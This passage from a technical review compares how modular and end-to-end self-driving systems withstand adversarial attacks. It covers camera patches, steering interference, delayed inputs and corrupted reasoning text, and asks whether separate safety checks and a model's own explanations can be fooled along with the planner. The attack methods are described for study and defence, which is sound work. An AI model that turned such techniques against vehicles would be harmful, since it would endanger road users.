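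In the closed-loop tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrupted the text at random at every step, without searching for the worst version. Alpamayo-1 still showed a sustained deviation from its normal route in 72% of 50 simulated runs, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 48%. Before the six incidents in which Alpamayo-1 left the road, its reasoning had shifted on average while its path had hardly changed, so reading the reasoning might have given some warning. Before the one wrong-lane incident, its path had shifted while its reasoning had hardly changed. Seven incidents are too few to show when checking the reasoning is useful.

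Alpamayo-1 mostly ignored malicious instructions that were clearly written. A simple filter that standardised the text and corrected its spelling also made the attacks much less successful, though it wouldn't stop an attack through the cameras. These experiments test how closely the text and the path are linked, not how easily a roadside patch could fool either one. A camera attack designed to leave the explanation intact would be a more relevant test. But the weak link between text and path is a reason not to count the explanation as an independent check, since one model produces both from the same inputs.

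### What Waymo argues

The robotaxi company Waymo makes the best-known industry case for a separate check in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It calls its early collection of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain, and prefers a few large models. But it argues that a single network that turns pixels into steering risks failures that nobody can explain. Its solution is a separate safety system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks dangerous ones.

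Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes the model that proposes those paths. The model's components exchange learned vectors, and training signals pass through the whole model, as in UniAD. It also outputs explicit objects and road features, which Waymo uses for safety checks while the car is driving. In the terms used here, this is a jointly trained planner inside a hybrid system, so it would be wrong to cite Waymo as a defender of the traditional modular stack.

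It's less clear how independent the check is. The 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same model that generates the path. If the check relies heavily on those signals, an attack that hides a pedestrian from the model could hide the pedestrian from the check too. The 2026 post describes the safety system as separate but AI-based, so the system may have its own adversarial weaknesses. Waymo doesn't explain in either post which sensors or networks the check doesn't share with the model.

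Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). His examples are about AI models making things up, not about deliberate attacks. Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing networks that go directly from sensor data to steering commands, and notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a head start. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles of experience deserve weight on ordinary safety, but they are weak evidence about S(b), because neither post nor the interview includes an attack test and ordinary miles contain few if any attackers.

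### Independence and modularity

A check can work well against accidents but badly against attacks. In a hypothetical example, a policy plans a dangerous path in 40% of attacked runs, and a check normally catches 95% of dangerous paths. If the check's errors are independent of the policy's, a dangerous path gets through in 2% of attacked runs. If the attacker optimises against both and the check then catches only half, this rises to 20%. The check's value against attacks therefore depends on how hard it is to fool both at once, which depends mainly on what information they share.

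The experiments fit this fairly well. In OpenPilot, the same network produced the lane lines and the fallback path, and both failed together. PercepGuard's speed reading and TCP's satellite-navigation rule helped because a patch couldn't change either. PercepGuard detected fewer attacks when the attacker could also change the speed reading.

This suggests that most of the benefit comes from independent information, which either architecture can use. An end-to-end policy could run alongside a separate lidar program that brakes whenever something solid is in the planned path. That program would need its own simple perception, making the complete system partly modular, but the driving policy could remain a single network. A modular stack without such a check gets little protection from its intermediate outputs when the detector misses someone.

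Modularity makes some checks easier to build. Engineers can test a bounding box against a speed reading with a small program, and they know the planner will use that box. With a jointly trained planner, they would have to check the planned path itself or show that the planner can't act on anything the boxes leave out. The modular stack benefits only if its engineers build the check, give it information the attacker can't easily change, and keep false alarms low enough to leave it switched on.

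## Whether learned redundancy and memory absorb attacks

The strongest argument for end-to-end training is that it might prevent bad outputs, whereas a check catches them after the network has produced them. A network that has learned several tasks may have more than one way to detect that the road is blocked, and an attacker would have to defeat all of them. A planner that retains information from half a second ago may also be able to ignore one corrupted frame.

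### Attacking several tasks at once

In a network where one set of image features feeds separate branches for depth, lane lines and object types, the pixel changes that most increase the depth error may do little to lane-line detection, or even improve it. An attacker who wants every branch to fail has to compromise, and so does less damage to each branch than an attack designed for it alone.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define vulnerability as the rise in the average loss of M tasks after a very small change to the image. That rise is roughly proportional to the length of the tasks' average gradient, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, their formula simplifies to:

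vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With five unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), vulnerability falls to 45% of its single-task value. With five tasks at ρ = 0.5, it falls only to 77%, and adding more tasks at that ρ cannot bring it below 71%. The theorem assumes that the gradients average to zero over the dataset and are similar in size.

The bigger problem for driving is that the attacker can target the plan alone, and then there is no cancellation between tasks. Redundancy can then help only indirectly, if training on the extra tasks changes the shared features so that the plan is harder to attack.

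The theorem doesn't cover that case, but Mao and colleagues tested it on image tasks. They trained 110 networks, each on a main task and one auxiliary task, and attacked only the main one. Under attack, 90 of the 110 did better on the main task than a network trained on that task alone. The average improvement was about 10%.

In one test on street scenes, a network that only labelled each pixel as road, car and so on scored 48.6 out of 100 on clean images and 10.2 under a 100-step attack. A network that also learned to reconstruct its input image scored 49.6 and 11.2. The extra task raised the score under attack by one point, but both networks lost 38.4 points, so it made no difference to fragility when measured by points lost.

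### A larger test with stronger attacks

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the experiment with pictures of indoor scenes on 935 networks covering combinations of 11 tasks. They confirmed that extra tasks help against attacks that limit the total size of the change to the image. Against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the usual rule in the driving studies, extra tasks did not reliably help when the limit was above 4 out of 255. Mao and colleagues had used a per-pixel limit of 4 for their 110 networks.

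Larger networks did worse. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task versions of the image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. UniAD's image network, a ResNet-101, is between these two in size.

Some of the apparent protection also came from weak attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues first used PGD, the standard step-by-step gradient attack, and then two adaptive attacks: Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size, and their own method, which rebalances the tasks as it runs. An edge-finding task looked more robust under PGD when paired with any of four other tasks than it did alone, but under Auto-PGD it was less robust with each of them.

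The table gives the worse of the two adaptive results for each network, as S(b) requires. Each number is the rise in error as a multiple of the error on clean images. All tasks had equal weight in training.

| Task under attack | Trained alone | With its most helpful partner | With its least helpful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel labelling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Depth | 23.9 | 13.5 | 25.0 |
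| Straight-line distance | 20.2 | 15.1 | 26.0 |
| Surface direction | 19.0 | 13.1 | 17.8 |
| Edge finding | 90.2 | 135.4 | 171.8 |

Surface-direction estimation gained robustness from every partner task and edge detection lost robustness with every one, so the choice of task matters more than the number of tasks. Depth and straight-line distance, which are nearly the same task, were each other's most helpful partners. The theorem favours unrelated tasks, so one might expect the opposite, although it concerns attacks on all the tasks together.

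Changing how much each task counted in training probably only made the gradients harder for PGD to follow, without making the model more robust. For depth estimation trained with pixel labelling, the change cut the rise in error under PGD from 5.7 times to 1.3 times, but under Auto-PGD the rise was 17.2 times before the change and 18.3 times after it.

Neither study included a planner, and their networks split into parallel branches. UniAD's modules instead form a chain, so an extra task can give the planner useful evidence but can also pass an error on to it.

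### Why UniAD lost less than ST-P3

*RobustE2E* comes closest to testing redundancy in driving by comparing UniAD, which has five tasks, with ST-P3, which has one each for perception, prediction and planning. On average, the disturbances increased path error by about 59% (0.64 metres) for UniAD and about 83% (1.30 metres) for ST-P3. The share of planned paths that collide rose by 0.74 percentage points for UniAD and 1.66 for ST-P3.

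The paper attributes the difference to interaction between UniAD's tasks, which supposedly supply each other with missing information and correct each other's mistakes. That is possible, but comparing two planners can't separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effects of their other differences. UniAD is newer and had a lower path error before any attack. ST-P3 estimates depth to build its top-down view, while UniAD doesn't need an explicit depth estimate. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie and Li, 2023) found signs that detectors that don't estimate depth are more robust, so this difference might account for part of the gap.

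ST-P3 is also particularly sensitive to ordinary image noise, the random speckle that a poor sensor might produce. Noise increased its path error by 2.48 metres, while blur, bad weather and digital distortion together added 1.09 metres. If the averages include these disturbances, attacks don't explain all of the gap.

Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with the error-correction explanation, at least for attacks that affect tracking. The paper notes that UniAD's good lane mapping could not compensate for its failed tracking. Adding noise at only one point in UniAD also worsened performance on nearly every later task, and the paper concludes from this that the planner has little ability to recover from earlier errors.

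An ablation, which removes one part of a system and retests it, could separate these explanations. It would have to keep the image network, sensors, driving data, training time, planner size and planning loss the same. It should independently vary whether the extra tasks contribute to training and whether the planner can read the features of the modules that perform them. If training on the extra tasks helps even when the planner can't read those features, better shared features are the likely cause. If it helps only when the planner can read them, error correction becomes more plausible. The attacker would have to target the plan and design a new attack for each of the four versions. Each version would also need several training runs, since two networks of identical design can differ in robustness by chance.

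### What a memory does to one bad frame

Suppose a planner keeps a running average of its image features, m, and updates it with the new features z in every frame:

m(t) = 0.8 · m(t − 1) + 0.2 · z(t)

If an attack corrupts one frame, the memory shifts by only 20% of the disturbance. A planner that would have swerved at the full disturbance may not react to a fifth of it. But the memory still holds 16% in the next frame and about 7% after five frames. These shifts add up to the original disturbance, so the memory has spread it over time without removing any of it. That helps if the planner ignores small shifts, but not if each one turns the steering slightly and the turns accumulate.

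The memory absorbs little of a longer attack. Ten corrupted frames in a row shift it by 89% of the disturbance, and 10% of the disturbance remains after ten clean frames.

Learned memories are more flexible than a running average. UniAD, for example, carries its queries for road users from one frame to the next, and training determines what they keep. Such a network could learn to discard a frame that doesn't fit the previous ones. It could also store a convincing false object for a long time, and an attacker who has the weights could search for an image that the memory keeps. Modular trackers have the same trade-off, but their rules are fixed. For example, a tracker that bridges a gap in a pedestrian's boxes can also keep a false track for two seconds.

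Xie and Li found that clean earlier frames effectively mitigate attacks on camera-based detectors. A brief camera disturbance leaves clean frames in the memory, but a patch on the road usually stays in view as the car approaches, so the memory fills with corrupted frames. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), failures of vision-language driving systems lasted six to eight frames and were slightly longer in the system with a memory bank.

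Some attacks also produce errors that look like real movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose appearance changes with the viewing angle as the car moves. This makes the detected three-dimensional box shift consistently from frame to frame and causes unnecessary braking. Averaging over frames removes random errors, but it doesn't remove these because they all shift the box in a consistent direction.

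### Interference that comes and goes

In closed-loop tests, Sahu and colleagues varied how often they disturbed the cameras of Transfuser and Interfuser. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so an attack on every eleventh frame left ten clean frames, or half a second, between attacks. Without an attack, Transfuser's driving score was 100 and Interfuser's was 74.

| Interference | Transfuser: every 11th frame | Every 4th | Every frame | Interfuser: every 11th frame | Every 4th | Every frame |
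|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 36 | 18 | 0.1 | 70 | 26 | 1.5 |
| Ghost objects, pixel limit 4 | 60 | 1.1 | 23 | 42 | 70 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, pixel limit 8 | 60 | 22 | 5.4 | 42 | 35 | 50 |
| Electromagnetic, mild | 60 | 13 | 13 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Electromagnetic, medium | 22 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 42 | 100 |
| Electromagnetic, severe | 22 | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 13 | 60 |

Only blur grew steadily more harmful to both agents as it became more frequent. The other rows are erratic, and the scoring rule helps explain why. Each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and each red light by 0.7. On a completed route, a score of 60 fits one collision, 36 two, 22 three and 13 four. Two more collisions on a single drive could therefore lower the score from 60 to 22, and those might depend on whether the interference covered another car at the wrong moment. Sahu and colleagues suggest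 a similar explanation.

These results provide little evidence about learned memory. Transfuser plans from current sensor readings without storing earlier images, so a blurred frame can't remain in its features. Even so, blurring every eleventh frame cut its score by 64 points. One bad command can leave the car in a worse position or too close to another vehicle, and the next clean frame doesn't undo that. So if a car keeps driving badly after an attack ends in a closed-loop test, that alone doesn't show that the network's memory is responsible.

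Interfuser's smaller losses under intermittent blur don't settle the matter either, because nobody tested it with its safety controller turned off.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector with a very short memory. It takes images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, compares them across cameras and then between the two moments, and labels the newer images as clean or as one of the three kinds of interference. It was right on all 4,450 test samples, which came from a different route than the training samples, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. A much larger detector, CyberDet, was right 98% of the time.

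The detector's perfect score might not carry over to new kinds of interference, because it was trained on the same three kinds it was tested on. Some samples contained interference at both moments, so the detector had probably learned what each kind looks like as well as how to spot a sudden change. When the researchers used a method that looks for unusual images without learning specific attacks, it partly separated blurred images from clean ones but did not separate the other two kinds.

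Nobody tried to fool the detector either. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would need to control sound or electromagnetic signals with impractical precision. That may be true of those two methods, but the ghost objects are a digital attack and need neither.

Even with zero false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could be about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds if the errors were independent.

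### An old image with a current speed

Delaying an input can also be an attack. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) attacks policies that receive a camera image together with numbers such as the car's speed and its next waypoints. It replaces either the image or the numbers with those from ten steps earlier. An old image is real and has no added noise, but it no longer matches the current speed reading.

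The attacker saw the policy's commands but not its weights, and learned by trial and error when to attack and which input to delay. Each drive lasted at most 50 steps, and the attacker could interfere in up to 30 of them. The table shows the share of simulated drives in dense traffic that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are policies named after the reinforcement-learning methods used to train them. DARRL comes from earlier work on robust reinforcement learning.

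| Attack | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Random delays to one input | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Random delays to both inputs | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| Pixel noise at learned moments | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| Learned delays (STA) | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

The timing of the delays mattered far more than their presence. Random delays barely harmed the vision-language policy, while delays with learned timing made it crash in 62% of drives. DARRL was more vulnerable to pixel noise than to delays, so robustness to one kind of attack does not reliably predict robustness to another.

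STA doesn't test learned memory, though it is sometimes relevant to arguments about memory. As Xiong and Chang describe them, the policies combine a current image with current numbers, and the attacker keeps the old observations. A policy with memory might detect a sudden jump back in time in the camera image, or it might store the mismatch and carry it forward. We can't determine which from this experiment. The disturbances also weren't brief, since the attacker used about 24 to 27 steps per drive on average.

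Modular stacks can suffer from the same mismatch when they combine sensors. Xiong and Chang cite earlier work in which delaying one sensor by a single frame reduced a camera-and-lidar detector's score by 88.5%.

### One frame or sixteen

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, compared policies given one frame with policies given sixteen. They trained the policies on dry summer days in the countryside, then tested them without an attacker, changing up to three conditions, such as season, time of day or surroundings. Each drive lasted 200 simulator steps at 30 frames a second, just under seven seconds. The table gives average success rates for three policies without pretrained image features. A vision transformer compares patches of an image with one another, and a recurrent network passes a stored state from frame to frame.

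| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, one frame | 100% | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61% | 61% | 46% | 37% |
| Recurrent network, 16 frames | 59% | 54% | 45% | 39% |

Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame policies as more resilient to the first change. The 16-frame transformer's success rate fell by less than one percentage point, compared with 37 for the single-frame version. But the transformer started at 61%, and the single-frame policy still succeeded more often at every level.

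Averaged over all the changed conditions, the single-frame transformer succeeded in 57.2% of drives and the 16-frame version in 49.2%. The recurrent network succeeded in 47.0%, compared with 40.4% for a simpler single-frame network. Memory therefore doesn't always hurt driving, but adding frames without a good way of combining them gave no advantage over the best single-frame policy.

The test has limited relevance to attacks. At night every stored frame is dark, so the memory holds no clean frames. In that respect the test resembles a patch that stays in view more than a brief burst of interference. It also includes no search for the worst input, and a policy that handles darkness well could still be easy to attack.

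### Cars that remember stop signs

Production cars also have memory in their traffic-sign recognition, a function that finds signs and displays them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed signs to four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid the signs for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where each sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign and its position in memory until they had passed that place, however long that took.

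This makes a sign harder to hide, because one successful detection is enough to store it. It makes a false sign easier to plant for the same reason. Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x:

hidden sign succeeds = xᵐ

false sign succeeds = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five chances and x = 50%, hiding works 3% of the time and planting works 97% of the time. These formulas assume the chances are independent. If all five chances succeeded or failed together, both attacks would work 50% of the time.

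Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to printed signs that they filmed outdoors. The FTE attack hid a stop sign in 47.5% of frames on average, but in only 3% of frames filmed from 15 to 20 metres away. After allowing for memory, they estimated that the attack would succeed 5% of the time. They estimated that the SIB attack would succeed 45% of the time at hiding a sign and 88% of the time at making the detector report one that wasn't there, when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

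On the real cars, attacks made without inside knowledge of the cars' software failed in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. The results give little support to the idea that memory protected the cars, because the only car that any attack fooled had this memory, and the car without it resisted all six attempts to hide a stop sign. That car's detector was probably just hard to fool with these patterns. The tests recorded what the dashboard displayed, so they don't show whether a car would have braked.

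Still, the memory experiment is direct evidence that a car doesn't need an end-to-end policy to remember what it has seen. An engineer can store a sign's type and position in ordinary software, choose when to delete them, and inspect the record afterwards. If only the end-to-end policy had a memory, a comparison therefore couldn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of joint training.

### Separating memory from the car's position

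Retraining a planner without memory would also change how well it drives, as the 16-frame policies illustrate. A cleaner test would keep the planner's weights fixed and change only its stored features. Testers could attack a simulated car for half a second, stop, and save the simulator's state. They could then run the drive twice from that state, once with the memory left by the attack and once with a memory computed from clean images of the same half-second. Both runs would start with the same car position, speed, traffic and camera images. If the car crashed only in the first run, the stored features would have carried the attack's effect forward.

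The reverse swap would measure how much memory protects the car. During the attack, one car would keep its normal memory of the preceding clean frames, and the other would start with an empty memory. Since an empty memory may be unlike those the planner was trained on, testers would also need to run both cars without an attack. The attacker should optimise separately against each version, using the same number of corrupted frames but choosing when they occur. Otherwise, a memory that only disrupts the timing of an existing attack could be mistaken for one that resists new attacks.

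## What comparisons between architectures have found

A few studies have tested driving systems with different architectures against the same attack. Only one research group included a modular agent, and that group attacked the steering rather than the cameras.

### Interference with the steering

*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared two agents on a simulated freeway in CARLA with no junctions or traffic lights. The car had to drive at 16 metres a second and overtake six cars moving at 6 metres a second within 18 seconds. The modular agent was CARLA Autopilot, the simulator's built-in driver, which plans from a map and follows the plan with a conventional feedback controller. The other agent was a direct policy, a single network that learned to drive by trial and error with a numerical reward. Neither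 agent had a collision when tested without an attack.

The attacker was also a learned policy, with its own camera or motion sensor hidden on the car. It could alter the steering but not the throttle or brakes. It waited until the car was beside another vehicle, then tried to cause a side collision. It had no access to the driving agent's internals, but it could train against a copy of the agent in the simulator.

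Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, extended the work and give the steering rule, which runs ten times a second:

a(t) = 0.1 · (u(t) + δ(t)) + 0.9 · a(t − 1)

Here a is the steering command, u is the agent's adjustment, and δ is the attacker's addition. Both a and u range from −1 to 1, and the attack budget b limits the size of δ. If the agent didn't react, one second of steady interference at b = 1 would move the steering 65% of the way to its limit. At that budget the attacker can cancel the agent's strongest correction. Above b = 1, no agent, whatever its architecture, can offset a steady attack at full budget by steering alone, although it can still brake.

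The 2023 experiment used budgets from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with ten runs at each.

| | Modular agent | End-to-end agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average interference above which most attacks succeeded | About 0.6 | About 0.5 |
| Average time needed to cause a collision | 1.14 s | 0.87 s |
| Shortest time | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |
| Deviation from the path under weak interference | Smaller | Larger |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the modular agent was more resilient, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is small for an experiment with ten runs per budget. The experiment also counted only side collisions as successful attacks. An attack counted as a failure if the car hit the roadside barrier or ran into the back of another vehicle. Both outcomes are unsafe under S(b), so these thresholds don't show which agent drove more safely.

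The 2025 paper ranks agents mainly by how far they strayed from the planned path, and its results are more mixed. The modular agent was very robust to weak interference but highly susceptible to strong interference. The end-to-end agent was less precise with weak or no interference but coped better with strong interference. A third, "feature-fused" agent stayed stable under weak interference but got sharply worse once the interference passed a threshold.

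The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a car can stray further from its path and still hit fewer vehicles. But which architecture does better depends on the attack budget, so a study that tested only one budget could have found either result. Wu and colleagues also note that detectors based on the car's physics would miss attacks at only some of the budgets they tested. The end-to-end agent's advantage may therefore matter less against an attacker who needs to stay hidden.

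### Why the controller mattered

The modular agent's advantage under weak interference probably comes from its feedback controller. It is a PID controller, a standard design that computes a correction from the error e, which is the difference between where the car is heading and where the plan says it should head:

correction = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of past errors) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ set the strength of each part. If something keeps pushing the car to the left, the sum of past errors grows and the controller steers further right, whether the cause is an attacker, a crosswind or a flat tyre. Under strong interference, the correction reaches its limit while the sum keeps growing, and the controller can overshoot when the push ends. This might partly explain why the modular agent did badly at high budgets.

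The end-to-end agent had to infer the same error from images. Its view covered 300 degrees in 420 pixels, so a heading error of one degree shifted the scene by only 1.4 pixels. Its reward also combined path following with speed and safety. *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2023), a short version of the first study, suggests that this reward led the agent to trade precision for speed.

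The feature-fused agent helps separate these explanations. It is a neural network trained in much the same way as the end-to-end agent, but it receives eight numbers instead of images. Three of them are the error terms that a PID controller uses. Its stability under weak interference suggests that the benefit comes from an accurate measurement of the path error, which a learned policy can use too. The eight numbers don't include the positions of other cars, but the end-to-end agent's images show them. This might explain why the end-to-end agent performed better once the interference was strong enough to push it towards those cars.

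The comparison was essentially of how well a PID controller and a neural network hold a path while an attacker changes the steering. It did not test perception, because the attacker intervened after the agents had made their decisions. Autopilot has no camera-based detector that could miss a pedestrian and no tracker that could keep tracking a false one. The end-to-end agent also had an easier task than a real camera system, because its images came from CARLA with every pixel already labelled as road, vehicle and so on.

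Autopilot's results also depend on its settings, and different ones could have made the same modular architecture look much safer or much worse. Wu and colleagues chose an aggressive configuration, and in the 2025 version the car changed lanes only once it was within 2 metres of the vehicle ahead. They acknowledge that a very cautious configuration could avoid collisions by driving slowly and never overtaking.

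Retraining the end-to-end agent improved its driving under attack but made it drive worse when there was no attack. Giving it a second set of learned features for attacks avoided this problem, but the agent then needed a way to detect when to switch between the two sets. For the modular agent, the 2025 paper adds a learned correction that switches on when a detector finds a mismatch between the car's motion and its controls. This cut the deviation from the path under attack by up to 78%. Because the proposed design combines a conventional controller with a learned one, the study is a poor argument for choosing one architecture over the other.

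### Two end-to-end policies, one of them called modular

Zeng and colleagues attacked the cameras, which is closer to the main question. They compared Transfuser, which they call modular, with SimLingo, a vision-language model adapted for driving. Both are end-to-end policies by the definitions used here. Transfuser encodes camera and lidar data separately but combines the features inside one network, and Kapse also lists it as end-to-end.

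Zeng and colleagues tried six attacks on frames from each policy's own simulated dataset. An attack succeeded if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD. PerC-AL and NCF alter colours, while DiffAttack and the paper's own method, AFM, use image generators. The first two columns average the results for the two kinds of scene tested for each policy, and the last two give the results for attacks designed for one policy and used on the other.

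| Attack | Transfuser | SimLingo | Designed for SimLingo, used on Transfuser | Designed for Transfuser, used on SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 78% | 8% | 47% |
| PGD | 89% | 96% | 8% | 51% |
| DiffAttack | 61% | 60% | 13% | 48% |
| PerC-AL | 98% | 72% | 3% | 46% |
| NCF | 11% | 28% | 9% | 45% |
| AFM | 79% | 87% | 13% | 47% |

The direct success rate, averaged over the six attacks, is 70% for both policies. Each policy did worse than the other against three of the attacks, so Transfuser would have looked more robust in a test using only PGD, and SimLingo in one using only PerC-AL.

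The attacks also changed the images by different amounts. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, PerC-AL left SimLingo's images at about 0.96 and Transfuser's at about 0.2, so its two success rates, 98% and 72%, came from very different amounts of distortion.

The transfer results look more decisive. AFM attacks designed for SimLingo succeeded 13% of the time on Transfuser, while those designed for Transfuser succeeded 47% of the time on SimLingo. The simplest explanation is that Transfuser also uses lidar, which the attacks didn't alter, so it could still measure the distance to obstacles when its camera features were wrong.

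Differences in attack strength explain some of the AFM result, but not all of it. On a scale of visible difference where zero means none, AFM's images scored 0.02 when sent to Transfuser and 0.15 when sent to SimLingo. With FGSM and PGD, however, the images sent to Transfuser were more distorted than those sent to SimLingo, and still only 8% of those attacks on Transfuser succeeded.

The SimLingo column is also odd because all six transferred attacks succeeded between 45% and 51% of the time, regardless of how well they had worked directly. NCF succeeded against SimLingo in 28% of attempts when designed for it and in 45% when designed for Transfuser. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when an attacker without inside knowledge of a model does better than one who has it. SimLingo may have performed poorly on the transferred images for reasons unrelated to the attack, for instance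 if they came from Transfuser's dataset and showed an unfamiliar camera view. The paper doesn't report how often SimLingo's paths failed the same safety criteria on the unaltered images, and if that rate was already 40%, the transferred attacks did very little.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that any driving agent containing a Transformer is highly susceptible to AFM, whatever its architecture. Their direct attacks support this for two agents when the attacker can compute gradients through the Transformer. But a 13% success rate on Transfuser is weak evidence that an attacker needs to know only that the agent contains a Transformer.

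Zeng and colleagues tested only SimLingo in closed loop, on ten Bench2Drive routes, with an altered image every ten frames. Without an attack, it completed every route. Under AFM, it completed 17% of the distance on average and often left the road. Under NCF, the weakest direct attack on recorded frames, the car got stuck on all ten routes and completed none of the distance. Zeng and colleagues reasonably regard stalling as less serious than leaving the road, but a wrongful stop is still a failure under S(b). The ranking of attacks on recorded frames was therefore a poor predictor of their effects on driving, and the ranking of the two policies on those frames might also be a poor predictor of how they would drive under attack.

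### Three models that give driving advice

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* compares three vision-language systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. All three take camera images and describe in words what the car should do, but connect the image network to the language model in different ways.

In one simulated scene, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h and the attacker controls a poster on a bus shelter. In the other, it drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier and the attacker controls a billboard. The attacker designs patches for these surfaces to make the model recommend accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning into the barrier. The attacker has no access to the model's gradients and improves each patch by submitting about 6,000 images and observing the model's answers.

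*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) used the same models and very similar scenes to test whether a patch made for one model works on another. The table gives the share of frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action. The follow-up figures are for patches made for the model being tested.

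| | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3.8% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Crossing, first study | 73.1% | 71.8% | 68.4% |
| Crossing, follow-up | 76.0% | 84.4% | 71.7% |
| Highway, first study | 79.2% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Highway, follow-up | 78.3% | 85.7% | 73.9% |

All three models did badly, but their ranking was not consistent across the two studies. In the first study, the combined rates for the two scenes ranged from 73.5% to 76.0%, with error margins of 2.4 to 3.1 points. LeapVAD had the highest highway rate in the first study and the lowest in the follow-up, while OmniDrive went from the lowest to the highest. The ranking is hard to attribute to architecture when it changed between two studies by largely the same team.

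The first paper's explanations have the same problem. It suggests that the simple layer connecting OmniDrive's image network to its language model may make the system more robust by limiting the flow of information. It later uses the same layer to explain why OmniDrive was the most vulnerable model at the distances that matter for braking. Either explanation could be true, but the experiment didn't vary that layer while keeping everything else the same.

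LeapVAD has a component that explicitly looks for critical objects. Under attack, it still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames, compared with 21% for Dolphins, but it recommended accelerating in 68% of frames. Those percentages add up to 116%, so it must have done both in at least 16% of frames. A check for only the word "pedestrian" in LeapVAD's readable output would have passed those frames.

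Patches made for one model worked well on the others. At the crossing, a transferred patch produced unsafe advice in 58% to 72% of frames. Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success on the new model divided by its success on the model it was made for. They average the rates for patches transferred to each model and conclude that Dolphins is the most vulnerable and that OmniDrive's different image network partly protects it.

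One of the paper's transfer rates appears to use the wrong divisor. The LeapVAD patch succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive, which gives a transfer rate of 1.01. The paper reports 0.85, the result of dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch instead. Correcting this changes the ranking.

| Effect of other models' patches at the crossing | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
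|---|---|---|---|
| Average transfer rate, as published | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.814 |
| Average transfer rate, corrected | 0.820 | 0.886 | 0.814 |
| Average share of frames with unsafe advice | 63.5% | 65.2% | 65.3% |

OmniDrive looks the most vulnerable by transfer rate after the correction, but all three are within two percentage points of one another in their plain share of unsafe frames.

The baseline runs had no patch at all, so it's also unclear how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern. A poster with random colours might have confused the models too, and the studies would have scored that as high transfer. Testing such a poster would have taken almost no extra work. Both studies ran the car in a simulator but scored the model's advice on sampled frames, without counting collisions. The high rates are a good reason to worry about these models, but they don't measure S(b).

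Fernandez and colleagues also combined the three models' predictions as a defence, but unsafe advice still appeared in 58% to 64% of frames. They attribute roughly 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the image network rather than to the language model or the connection between them. If that's right, two driving systems with different image networks could differ greatly in fragility for reasons that have little to do with end-to-end training.

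### Scores without an attack

The newest direct comparison of modular and end-to-end driving, by Kapse, is a literature review and includes no attacks. It lists twelve yes-or-no questions to help engineers choose an architecture. The questions cover topics such as certification, traffic density and training data, but none is about deliberate interference.

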